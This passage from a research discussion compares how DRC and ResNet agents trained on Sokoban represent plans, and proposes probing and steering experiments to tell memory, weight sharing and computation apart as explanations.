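A rough version of this comparison is already possible. Bush and colleagues' DRC(3,3) solves 97.3% of unfiltered levels, slightly fewer than FAR.AI's ResNet. One-square probes on the DRC's individual layers reach a macro F1 of 87% to 94% for boxes, whereas the ResNet's best single layer reaches an F1 of 63.9%. The two studies calculate F1 differently, but converting the ResNet's score to a macro F1 would raise it only to about 70%. The inputs and test levels also differ, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, a DRC can apparently hold a clearer plan in a single layer than a ResNet does, even without playing better.

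### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The most direct test of memory would be to train a DRC(3,3) while wiping its state at every move. It would keep its gates, its board-shaped activations and its three passes with shared weights, and lose only what it carries between moves. This differs from wiping the memory of a finished DRC, which has been trained to use information from earlier moves. DeepMind's wiped DRC(1,1) is a small example of a network trained without memory, and Anokhin and colleagues have trained stacked ConvLSTMs with and without it. Probing these existing networks would be an easier first step.

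If probes can read long routes from every layer of the wiped DRC, the plan is readable without memory. If they can read only the next few pushes, the network probably needs memory to form long plans, because nine layer applications per move are too few to build a long route from scratch. Running the wiped network for nine passes per move, or 27 layer applications, would test this. If the long routes reappear, the network was short of computation rather than memory as such.

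An experimenter could test weight sharing by building a ResNet that repeats one block instead of stacking different ones. According to *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers have already built such networks and other designs that reuse a module, mostly for supervised learning. DeepMind's VIN, which is loosely related, did badly on Sokoban, but it is tiny and its structure is much more restricted than a ResNet's.

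If one probe could read the plan after every pass through the repeated block, while the ordinary ResNet needed a different probe for each block, weight sharing would be the likely reason. If the plan instead moved between channels from one pass to the next, the stage of the computation would matter more than the shared weights. This is possible because one channel in FAR.AI's DRC changes its meaning between the first and third tick of each move.

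A repeated block would also give a feedforward network the option of more computation, through extra passes on the same board. If its plan and solve rate improved, that would show that a network can benefit from extra computation without memory between moves. But the extra passes might not help. Taufeeque and colleagues cite an argument by Knutson and colleagues (2024) that networks designed to vary their amount of computation generalise poorly and do not learn correct algorithms.

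Comparing steering would require testing the same edits on both kinds of network, on the same hard levels. The experimenter would have to try several depths in the ResNet, scale the edits to the activations, and include random vectors as a baseline. If the edits succeeded about as often in the ResNet as in the DRC, that would show that an agent can act on a plan it computes afresh at every move. If they worked no better than random vectors at any depth, that would suggest that the readable routes in the ResNet do little to determine its moves.

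All these comparisons need several networks of each design, but each of the two main studies probed only one ResNet. The four extra DRC(3,3) networks that Taufeeque and colleagues examined suggest that DRCs plan in fairly similar ways across seeds, but it is unknown whether ResNets do too. With one network per design, even a large gap might come from the particular networks rather than their designs. With five of each, if design made no difference, the chance that every DRC would score higher than every ResNet is 1 in 252.
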